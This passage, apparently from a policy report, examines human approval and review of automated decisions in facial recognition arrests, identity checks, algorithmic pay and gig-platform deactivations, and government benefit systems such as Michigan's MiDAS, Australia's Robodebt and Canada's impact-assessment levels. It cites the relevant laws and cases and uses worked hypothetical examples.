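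The sheriff's office told reporters that it was wrong to assume facial recognition had been the deciding factor. But Reason found that the lineup was the only other investigative technique anyone had identified in the case. Richardson's time cards are like Joan's payslips, because the police would have learned more from one phone call to his employer than from comparing the two faces again.

### The 2024 settlement

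Robert Williams sued Detroit in 2021. The city admitted no liability, but in June 2024 it agreed to rules that it must follow for at least four years. The rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024).

| Step | Who must agree | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| Search | An examiner | The case involves a violent crime or a serious home invasion, the person pictured probably played a part in it, and the image is good enough |
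| Lead | Two examiners and a supervisor | The candidate in the database appears to be the person in the image |
| Photo lineup | A supervisor | Reliable evidence from another source links the suspect to the crime |
| Arrest or warrant request | The investigator's commanding officer and the commanding officer of Investigative Operations, in writing | Reliable evidence beyond the lead and any lineup identification supports it |

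The first rule alone would have protected Williams, because shoplifting watches without violence is not on the list. The department also may no longer hold a photo lineup with somebody who didn't see the suspect in person. Woodruff's case involved a violent crime, so the search could have gone ahead. Her protection would have depended on the third rule, which doesn't allow a lineup when police have only a lead.

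The lineup rules include other precautions. The officer who presents the photographs must not know which one is the suspect, the witness sees them one at a time, and nobody may tell her that software was involved. These precautions stop an officer from hinting at the answer, but an innocent man who looks like the culprit will still look like him, even in a different photograph. The requirement for other evidence matters more because it keeps him out of the lineup.

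Examiners must also disclose facts that could make a reviewer doubt the lead. Their report must include the original image, every change they made to it, the date of the candidate's photograph, and the dates of any other photographs of that person in the database. In Woodruff's case, a report like this would have shown the two commanding officers how old the 2015 picture was. The report must also include a warning that every result is false if the real suspect isn't in the database. Investigators must attach the report to any warrant request, and prosecutors receive it if they file charges, so people outside the police can challenge the match too.

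The commanding officers still have to judge whether the other evidence is independent and reliable. The form they sign has boxes for items such as a DNA match, phone records and "witness statements". A statement from a witness who recognised the suspect's voice would add independent evidence, while one from an acquaintance who thinks the blurry still looks like him would mostly repeat what the software did. The two officers also work for the department that wants the case solved. As an outside check, Williams's side can go back to the court if the city breaks the agreement, but it would first have to learn of the breach.

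The agreement also required police to audit, within 180 days, every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a facial recognition lead. They had to tell the prosecutor about any case that rested only on the lead, or on the lead and a lineup. The audit resembles the search that Joan's office made for other people with bunched pay, and it can help people who never learned how the police had found them.

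### What the fall in searches shows

Detroit police made 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update. Only one of the nine produced a lead. All nine were for Black men, and the three people Detroit police are known to have wrongly arrested after a false match are also Black.

The settlement probably explains part of the fall, because investigators have less reason to request a search if they need other evidence before they can use the result. But searches had already dropped by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023, before the settlement, and Woodruff's arrest and lawsuit may also have made officers cautious.

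Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false match, which protects people whether or not the approvers catch mistakes. But with so few searches, the figures can't show that the approvers do catch them. Suppose one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest under the old rules, and the new rules left that rate unchanged. There would still be a 69% chance that none of the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 led to a wrongful arrest.

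The published numbers also omit how often a second examiner or commanding officer refused, which the department could count from the "denied" box on its approval form. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's Board of Police Commissioners, told BridgeDetroit that it was good if police hardly used the technology, which she wanted to keep for a last resort. The numbers don't show how many crimes went unsolved because nobody ran a search, which someone whose attacker is still free might want to know.

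### Missing reviews in New York

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) runs far more searches than Detroit. Its Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 in 2025. Under NYPD policy, a second person must review a possible match and a supervisor must approve it before it goes to investigators, who may treat it only as a lead.

The department's inspector general, an independent city watchdog, published an investigation of these rules on 17 November 2026. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that about 33% of the Intelligence Division's searches in 2024 and 2025 were recorded as having had no supervisory review. A different section made the 26,000 searches in the title, so the 33% figure doesn't apply to them. The inspector general also found that the written rules were unclear about when a supervisor had to be involved.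 Other units had not recorded their peer reviews, so nobody can tell whether those reviews took place.

Even complete records wouldn't show that a review was careful. Between October 2023 and October 2025, the NYPD approved 98 requests to have US Customs and Border Protection run searches on its behalf. The records contained little explanation of why anyone had approved a request. They also contained no refusals, which is the warning sign described in the previous section.

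Officers can also avoid an approval requirement by getting someone else to run the search. The inspector general investigated after the Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, filed a complaint titled *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). In one case, a police investigator got a fire department official to search for a pro-Palestinian demonstrator with Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service. A judge later found that this clearly broke NYPD policy. The inspector general recommended formal authorisation and auditable records for searches through outside agencies. A rule that applied to the investigator's use of any match, wherever it came from, would be harder to get around.

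The same complaint described the arrest of Trevis Williams, who is unrelated to the Detroit case. In April 2025, police arrested him over an act of public indecency in Manhattan. He said they were looking for a man 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, he spent two days in custody, and his lawyer said prosecutors continued even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. A reviewer who had the witness's description should have stopped the arrest, but one who looked only at his face could have missed the difference in height.

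### What Britain's inspectors found

British police run more than 300,000 facial recognition searches a year on recorded images, mostly against custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2025), a trained operator assesses each possible match and the investigating officer then reviews it. The officer knows about the crime and can find out where the suspect was, but also has to understand that the match isn't proof.

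A facial recognition match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identity in England and Wales. In 2026, the police inspectorate reported that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Investigators also didn't always look for other evidence before they acted. In a survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year, though the survey reached only 13% of eligible users and may not represent the rest.

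LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that the inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. There may be more, because only 12 of the 43 forces met the requirement to audit 1% of their records. Ten of those 12 audited more than 1%. Of the other forces, 22 sent incomplete figures or none, seven had no auditor, and two had auditors who could not get into the database.

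The checks matter most for Black and Asian people, because the software has made far more mistakes about them. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the database's software at a low threshold with photographs that should not have produced a match. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the software returned false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, including 9.9% of Black women.

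Suppose police search for 10,000 white people and 10,000 Black people who aren't in the database. At these rates, the software returns a false match for four of the white people and 550 of the Black people. If pairs of reviewers let through 12% of false matches, as the correlated pair did in the previous section, about 66 remain among the Black people and probably none or one among the white people. The reviewers remove most of the errors, but a search for a Black person is still about 137 times as likely to end in a false match. Reducing the disparity requires better software or a higher threshold.

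Police raised the threshold after the test, which reduced both false matches and useful ones. In November 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change, but it lowered the threshold later that month after officers complained about the results. The government has since chosen new software and expects it to solve the problem. Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reports that police were confident that training and procedures protected the public from the bias in the old software. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' findings on training.

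The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had led to any wrongful arrests. To find out, forces would have to record every search and its outcome, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch says many searches go unrecorded. A suspect whose name came from an unrecorded search may never learn that there was a match to challenge.

### How many wrongful arrests are known?

As of June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after a false match. Legal Aid says it has seen seven such arrests in New York over five years, some of which may be among the 15. In Britain, Big Brother Watch cites the cases of a roofer whom prosecutors took to court and Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), written by Choudhury's lawyer, quotes a statement by police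 and crime commissioners that the lack of evidence of harm in individual cases was "more by luck than design".

Dividing these few cases by hundreds of thousands of searches doesn't show that the error rate is tiny. Most searches don't lead to an arrest, and the counts include only people who found out that software was involved and could prove they were somewhere else. Someone with no alibi might plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, and his case wouldn't appear in the counts.

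### When the software rejects the right person

In a one-to-one check, the person being identified usually knows straight away when the result is wrong and is well placed to dispute it. Asking two people to confirm each rejection might help a little, but the person most needs someone who can look at other proof of their identity.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published new digital identity guidelines in 2025. They apply to federal agencies, and many companies follow them voluntarily. When a service uses face software to check the identity of someone signing up, the guidelines allow the software to wrongly reject no more than one person in 100.

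The guidelines require a redress process for people whom the software wrongly rejects. Organisations must document it, make it accessible and trackable, and publish instructions that are easy to find. Staff must review the evidence impartially, ask for more where they need it and settle the problem quickly. Support staff must be available to override an algorithm's result, and must know the other ways of getting the service. Organisations must also use what they learn from complaints to improve the system. For people who can't get through the normal process, the guidelines provide for a "trusted referee", a trained person who can judge other evidence, and for somebody who knows the applicant to vouch for them.

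Someone the software wrongly rejects can therefore ask to deal with a person, offer to show a passport or visit in person, and track her complaint until she gets an answer. The guidelines set no deadline and don't give her a right to sue. If she loses money or work because of the rejection, she may have to rely on another law.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, challenged his removal from the platform under discrimination law. Uber asked couriers to take selfies, which software compared with their profile pictures. It removed him in 2021, citing "continued mismatches". When he asked for a person to look at his photographs, Uber told him that its decision was final. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, helped to fund his claim and criticised Uber for not giving him a clear and effective way to challenge the technology. Uber restored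 his account and paid him a settlement in 2024. It maintained that its checks included robust human review and that the face software was not the reason he had lost access. The case never reached a full hearing, so no tribunal decided who was right.

Manjang was the same man throughout, and anyone who met him and checked his passport could have confirmed this in five minutes, but it took a lawsuit to settle the question. A company can reasonably worry that impostors would also ask for a human reviewer, so it can ask for evidence that an impostor would struggle to produce, such as a visit to an office with the original document.

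An identity check should never be the only way into an essential service. If Joan's benefits office put a face check in front of its online appeals form, a false rejection would stop her from getting her $900 back and from complaining about the rejection. The office could let her start the appeal by phone or post and confirm her identity later, before paying her.

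## Who must agree before software sets pay or ends someone's work?

Pa Edrissa Manjang lost his Uber Eats account, so he knew something had gone wrong. Software can also take small amounts of money from people who keep their jobs, and they may not notice. About four in ten US workers get their schedules or assignments from automated systems, according to an article in the National Law Review.

| How software affects pay | Example | What can go wrong |
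|---|---|---|
| Rates for each task | An app offers one driver €12 for a trip and another €9 | The second driver never learns of the higher offer |
| Shift allocation | A shop's software gives the busiest shifts to its best-rated staff | The hourly rate stays the same, but some people get too few hours to live on |
| Bonuses tied to scores | A call centre pays extra to staff whose customers rate them above 4.5 | Customers mark staff down for the company's prices |
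| Automatic deductions | Timekeeping software takes off half an hour for lunch | People who worked through lunch lose the pay |

### How a lost signal costs a worker $290

Nadia Holt, a hypothetical warehouse worker, earns $20 an hour. Her handheld scanner records every item she picks. One Wednesday she works in a cold store with no signal, so the timekeeping software receives nothing between 1:00 and 3:30. It edits her timesheet to show two and a half hours of unpaid absence, which costs her $50.

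The edit also cuts her attendance score from 100% to 93.75%. The warehouse pays a weekly bonus of $60 to anyone above 95%, so she loses that too. The shift software offers Saturday overtime first to people above 95%, and none is left for Nadia. She would have worked six hours at $30 an hour, so the lost signal has now cost her $290.

| Step | Who could block it | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
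| The software turns the gap into an absence | Her supervisor, if every edit needed his confirmation | The payroll office, once the scanner uploads its stored records or Nadia complains |
| The employer pays her $750 instead of $800 | Nadia, if she could see and dispute the edit before payday | The payroll office, a labour agency or a court |
| She loses the bonus | A manager, if bonuses waited for open disputes | The same manager, if the payroll office passes on the correction |
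| She loses the Saturday shift | Nobody, in practice | Nobody, though the employer could pay her for it or offer her another |
| The employer keeps the rule that no signal means no work | A German works council; an American union, to a lesser extent | A manager who notices how many edits come from the cold store |

If the payroll office corrects only the timesheet, Nadia gets back $50 of the $290. To correct the rest, the office has to find every later decision that relied on the wrong entry, and it can do that only if the bonus and shift systems record the data they used.

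Case approval would take little time here. If the software edits 15 timesheets a week and the supervisor spends five minutes on each, the total is 75 minutes. He also has evidence that the software lacks, because he sent Nadia to the cold store himself.

### Two reviewers and no conversation

Uber drivers rarely have a supervisor who has met them. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber had told each driver that its decision was final, and in three of the messages it did not specify what the driver had allegedly done.

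According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that people had made these decisions. Its software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then decided, which on paper was two-person verification. Under internal protocols, they were to consider other facts besides the software's findings.

The court held that Uber had closed three of the accounts solely by automated means, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the risk team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown its checks were much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

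The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before it closed his account. The interview gave him a chance to answer the accusation and made it plausible that a person had really taken part in the decision, though it doesn't prove that he had cheated. In the other three cases, two signatures had not persuaded the court that there was real human involvement.

Uber also refused to explain its fraud checks, saying that drivers could use the information to evade them and competitors could copy them. The court ruled that this did not justify telling the three drivers nothing. Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their general weights, according to ADCU, a union for app-based drivers that helped bring the case. Later in 2023, a lower court in Amsterdam found that Uber had not complied for two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

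### The €825 million fine

In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of a different group of Uber drivers, which grew to 171. The case moved to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022.

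Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, it temporarily blocked accounts automatically when it suspected fraud or when ratings were too low, and permanently closed those whose ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the authority considered that merely telling drivers their account is closed does not meet the GDPR's duty to explain.

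Reuters reports that Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine.

| Issue | Dutch authority | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Software blocked accounts without human involvement | Suspensions were usually brief, and a person reviewed any permanent closure |
| Low ratings | Software permanently closed some accounts | It never automated permanent closures |
| Number of drivers | It has published no total | 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 |
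| Amount | A fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025 | Disproportionate |

Data protection authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and they don't calculate the fine as damages for each victim. This fine was about 1.85% of turnover. Dividing it by the 126 Uber drivers makes it look disproportionate, at about €6.5 million each, but that count covers only one year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud.

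Records could settle the dispute about permanent account closures if Uber logged which employee opened each driver's file, what the employee read and how often the employee disagreed with the software. Judges could then see whether anybody really reviewed the cases. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the authority accepted that Uber could use human review, but said that a review must be able to change the result.

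Even a brief suspension can be costly. A driver who earns €150 a day loses €600 if Uber blocks him for four days and then clears him. Uber has good reason to act at once if a passenger may be in danger. But if the software suspects a driver of taking a detour to raise the fare, Uber could refund the passenger and let the driver work until somebody has heard his side.

Uber has appealed, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reported no outcome as of 4 November. The law firm Hunton notes that the authority accepts Uber has changed its practices. The fine won't compensate any driver, and one who lost his account in 2018 has already waited eight years. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers get their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation.

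### Joint approval in German works councils

In the Uber cases, judges and regulators examined the software years after drivers had lost their income. German law lets employees' representatives block some systems before an employer uses them. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, a body separate from any trade union. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement on several matters that would affect Nadia if she worked in Germany:

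- technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which German courts take to include any system capable of doing so, whatever the employer wants it for;
- the principles for calculating pay, and new methods of paying people;
- piece rates, bonus rates and similar pay linked to performance;
- when shifts start and end, and temporary overtime.

The warehouse would therefore need the council's agreement for its scanner tracking, its bonus rule and its system for giving out Saturday shifts. If the employer introduced the tracking without agreement, the council could ask a court to stop it. The council could not use these powers to demand general wage increases, because unions and employers negotiate those. It also has no say on matters already settled by a statute or a binding union contract.

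If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. The committee has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair, whom a labour court appoints if the sides can't agree on one. The chair doesn't vote in the first round. If the vote is tied, the committee discusses the matter again and the chair votes in the second round. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement, and a court can review whether the committee exceeded its discretion. So a council can delay a system and win conditions, but it may not be able to block the system permanently.

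An American employer with a unionised workforce must also bargain over pay, but it can usually impose its final offer if the talks reach a genuine deadlock. A German employer has to persuade the neutral chair or compromise with the council, so it has a stronger reason to accept safeguards that cost little. A council at Nadia's warehouse might agree to the tracking if a supervisor confirmed each unpaid gap, bonuses waited until disputes were settled, and the employer reported monthly how many edits it had reversed.

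The works council can block software that scores workers, but it has less power over dismissals, including those of workers with low scores. The employer must give the council the reasons for each dismissal and hear its views, and a dismissal without this step is void. The council can object, but the employer may go ahead anyway, and the employee can then sue.

Since 2021, German law has presumed that a works council needs an expert when it has to assess artificial intelligence, and the employer pays. However, an employer doesn't always need the council's agreement to introduce AI. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT under guidelines that the council had not approved. Employees used the website through their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see who had used it, when or for what. Company accounts with usage logs would probably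 have needed the council's agreement, because the employer could have used the logs to monitor staff.

The limits in an agreement also matter once a system is running. In May 2025, Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded an employee €200 for losing control of his data. His employer had tested Workday, a personnel management system, with real employee data. Its agreement with the works council allowed it to transfer data such as names and work email addresses, but it had also sent salary details and tax numbers to its parent company.

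The main weakness of the German model is that it leaves out many workers. Works councils exist only where employees have elected them, and well under half of private-sector employees have one. Self-employed drivers can't elect one.

### What platforms must do under the EU directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery services. Its rules on automated decisions protect self-employed people as well as employees. A person must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, even if the platform argues that it had a good reason to automate the decision. This goes further than the GDPR on the point that Uber and the Dutch authority dispute.

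The worker must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't.

The rules on pay are weaker. Software may still set the price of a delivery without a person's approval. The platform must tell people what kinds of decisions its software makes, including decisions about earnings, and which factors count most. It must explain individual decisions on request and give written reasons if it refuses to pay for completed work.

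Suppose software offers a courier €1 less than usual on each of 60 deliveries a week. She loses €60, but she would have to ask about 60 separate prices, each of which might have a plausible explanation. Somebody who saw the prices for hundreds of couriers could spot the pattern much more easily. The directive entitles workers' representatives to detailed information about the systems and requires platforms to involve them in evaluating the effects of automated decisions at least every two years.

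Platforms must also consult employees' representatives before they introduce such a system or change it substantially. Unlike a German works council, the representatives can't block the decision. If they asked a delivery company to stop using acceptance rates to set pay, the company would have to discuss the request but could then keep using them.

The duty to consult covers only employees. The directive presumes that a person is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, but the platform can rebut this. In January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life. Drivers whom a court considers self-employed would keep their right to reasons and review, but not the collective right to consultation.

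EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they must notify the European Commission when they do. If a country misses the deadline, a courier there generally can't rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

### California's rules on discipline and dismissal

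California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bans most employers in the state from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. It doesn't cover gig work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

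Suppose Nadia worked in California, and her employer dismissed her on the software's recommendation after it recorded three false absences, all from the cold store. According to a guide for employers in the National Law Review, the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the data that the system used "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". A reviewer who opened the scanner log would find three long gaps and might think they confirmed the absences. One who asked her supervisor would learn that she had been at work. The Act permits either method, so it doesn't guarantee that the reviewer has any evidence that the software lacked.

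The Act doesn't define "primarily relies" either. A manager might say that she dismissed Nadia for the three absences and a poor attitude, and that the software only reminded her of the absences. But once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

But Nadia may not know that software was involved. The employer must send her a notice only if it primarily relied on the system, so an employer that decides it didn't will send nothing. If she does get the notice, it must say that a person corroborated the output and give her a contact. She can then ask for a description of the data about her. The notice comes with the dismissal, so she can't use it to prevent the mistake.

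The penalty is $500 for each violation. Suppose an employer dismisses 400 people a year on a system's recommendation, and a proper review takes an hour and costs $50. Reviewing every case would cost $20,000. If the employer skipped every review, it could owe $200,000, but only if the state found and punished every violation. If the chance of that were one in ten, the expected penalty would equal the cost of the reviews. Courts can also award punitive damages, which could make breaking the law much more expensive.

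Workers can't sue under the Act for their own lost wages. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, and employees can also sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf. A union contract can waive the requirements if it does so explicitly, sets pay and conditions and protects against algorithmic discrimination. A union could replace the statutory review with a stronger one, such as a hearing before the dismissal, but the Act doesn't require the contract to include one.

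SB 947 has no general rule for pay, so it wouldn't cover the $50 deduction or the lost bonus unless the employer imposed them as discipline. Nadia would still have an ordinary claim for unpaid wages, because her employer owes her for the hours she worked, whatever its software recorded. That claim might not recover pay for the Saturday shift, which she never worked.

SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, was broader than SB 947. It would have required employers to notify workers before using automated systems for many kinds of decisions, including pay and schedules, and it covered independent contractors as well as employees. Newsom objected that it would impose unfocused notice requirements even on businesses with harmless tools. SB 947 dropped the advance notice and excluded gig workers, so a Californian Uber driver who lost his account could not use it.

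### Proposals on algorithmic pay

Several American bills would regulate pay directly. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act fostering artificial intelligence responsibility* (2025) defines employment decisions to include wages, hours, schedules and access to work, and it applies equivalent rules to independent contractors. Employers would have to tell people in writing what monitoring data they collect and whether automated systems use it, and employees could ask for corrections.

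One provision seems to fit Nadia's case well. Employers could not take adverse action based on tools that continuously count minutes of activity, except for egregious misconduct. The warehouse could hardly dock her pay for a gap in the scanner log, but it could still use monitoring to administer wages, for example by having her clock in and out at the door.

The Massachusetts bill also defines "meaningful human oversight" as review by someone who understands the tool, has time and resources, and has the authority to dispute an output, rerun it or recommend its rejection. This is better than the Colorado definition, which doesn't mention time. But the bill's minimum doesn't include the power to change a decision, so a manager may still ignore a reviewer's recommendation.

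In Congress, the No Robot Bosses Act would let workers sue for lost wages or statutory damages of up to $20,000 per violation, and twice that for wilful or repeated violations. The critical article in the National Law Review says the bill has limited support and is unlikely to advance. New York and New Jersey are considering bills similar to California's.

Another federal bill, the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, would restrict the use of surveillance data to set an individual's pay. Representatives Greg Casar and Rashida Tlaib introduced it in July 2025. An app that learns a driver is behind on his rent and accepts almost anything on the last three days of the month could offer him €9 for a trip that it offers others for €12. The software has made no mistake, so a human reviewer who checked the data would have nothing to correct. A rule against this kind of pay setting has to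 ban the practice itself. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

Employers object that broad definitions would catch routine software. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 7 partly because of the burden on businesses that use ordinary personnel tools. Companies also argue that performance pay requires data about individuals, and that changing prices bring drivers out when passengers need them. These are reasonable objections to restricting all automated pay. A salesperson who gets 5% of every sale can check her commission, and a fare that doubles for every driver during a storm doesn't depend on any driver's debts.

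Their objections are weaker against a narrower rule. A law could allow pay to vary with the work, the place and the time, but ban companies from basing it on predictions of how little a particular person will accept. It could also require a person with independent evidence to confirm each deduction before payday. Until a deduction was confirmed, the employer would pay the usual wage and recover any overpayment later. In Nadia's week, her employer would risk at most the $50 for the disputed hours and the $60 bonus by waiting.

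## Who must approve a system before government uses it on benefits, liberty or legal rights?

The agency that wants a system is usually the one that approves it. In Michigan and Australia, agencies approved systems and then used them to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people without proof that they owed it. People who live on benefits have no body like a German works council, which can delay its employer's software until the employer answers its questions.

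### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported. Where the two differed, the system could send the claimant an online questionnaire that included a question about whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software could issue a fraud finding against her without anyone looking at her file. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer opened because they had found work and stopped claiming.

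The software's arithmetic caused some of the discrepancies. Employers report pay by the quarter, and the software could spread that pay evenly over the 13 weeks. Somebody who worked for six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits for seven would appear to have worked all 13 weeks.

A claimant found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with 12% interest. If the benefits came to $2,000, she could owe $10,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

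According to a review the state completed in 2017, the software alone had made about 40,200 fraud findings by August 2015, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff played some part in another 22,600, and 44% of those were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the staff helped.

The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

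### Robodebt and the averaged income

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt. Unemployment benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme's software divided the tax office's figure for a person's yearly earnings by 26 and compared the result with what the person had declared. People often needed payslips from years earlier to explain a difference, and those who couldn't explain it could receive a debt notice based on the average.

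Suppose the benefit is A$520 a fortnight and recipients lose 50 cents for every dollar they earn above A$100. Tom Keane, a fictional recipient, works for the first half of the year and claims benefits for the second.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| His earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None, as he didn't claim | A$520 |
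| Benefit due on his real earnings | None | A$520 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None | A$70 |

The software would calculate that the government had overpaid him by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even though he owes nothing. The scheme could add a 10% recovery fee, bringing his bill to A$6,435.

Averaging works for people whose pay hardly changes, which is unlikely to be true of people who move on and off benefits. An average can still be a useful reason to check a case. A three-month average would have given Joan's office reason to doubt the flag. The Australian government, however, used the average as proof of a debt.

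The Australian government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million. In November 2019, it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on income averaging had no proper legal basis. It repaid the money, dropped the remaining debts and settled a class action for another A$112 million. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. There is no reliable error rate because the government abandoned these debts without working out which recipients it had overpaid.

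### Which approval could have stopped them?

A government lawyer could have stopped Robodebt before it started. In 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for benefits policy advised that averaging was not consistent with the legislation. Ministers approved the scheme in 2015 without having that advice. A royal commission found in its 2023 report that the proposal they approved did not disclose the averaging or the need to change the law.

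Appeals didn't stop it either. From 2017, members of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government accepted the rulings for the people concerned but kept using averaging for everybody else. Outsiders couldn't easily see the pattern, because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level.

Requiring two caseworkers to confirm each debt would have achieved little if both had relied on the tax office's income total. Before Robodebt, staff often asked employers for payslips, and much of the scheme's appeal was that it avoided this slow work.

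In Michigan, legal advice might not have been enough to catch the problem, since looking for fraud is lawful, but a small trial would have been. If an approver had asked investigators to check 20 of the software's fraud findings, chosen at random, they would have found about 17 mistakes on average. The check would have taken a few days and required no expertise in software.

Both systems also used simple arithmetic that any official could have followed. To find the fault, the approvers needed to know the law and what had happened to a few real people. They also needed the power to refuse approval.

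### Canada's four levels

Canada has had a formal approval process for such systems since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal systems that make or support decisions affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests. A department must assess the system before launch, and the result places it on one of four levels. The government amended the directive in June 2025 after its fourth review.

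The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A system's percentage score on these questions determines its level. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and the process for challenging decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

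| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Outside peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two, with separate reports |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person | A person |
| Explanation | A general one, published | A personal one as well, after a refusal | Same as level II | Same as level II |
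| Ways to challenge the decision | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister, as proposed in 2024 | Same as level I | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is a senior civil servant in charge of a programme, a deputy head runs the whole department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. Before the 2025 amendment, levels I and II needed no approval. The new approver's rank for those levels comes from the consultation draft, Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, which officially summarises the final amendment, mentions stronger senior-level accountability but doesn't list the ranks. The draft also proposed that departments log complaints and every case in which staff overrode the software,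 and that ways to challenge a decision be timely, effective and easy to use.

To see how the scoring works, suppose Joan's office were a Canadian federal department and its software scored as follows.

| Area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 4 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people | 40 | 52 |
| Data | 20 | 55 |
| Total | 90 | 169 |

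The total is 53%, which is level III, so a person would have to make the final decision to stop Joan's payment. If the office earned 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, the score would fall to 76.5, or 45%. That is level II, where the software may stop payments by itself. The office might earn those points by consulting widely and keeping excellent records, and Joan would then lose the protection of having a person decide. It would make more sense for the deduction to reduce the paperwork but keep the requirement for a person.

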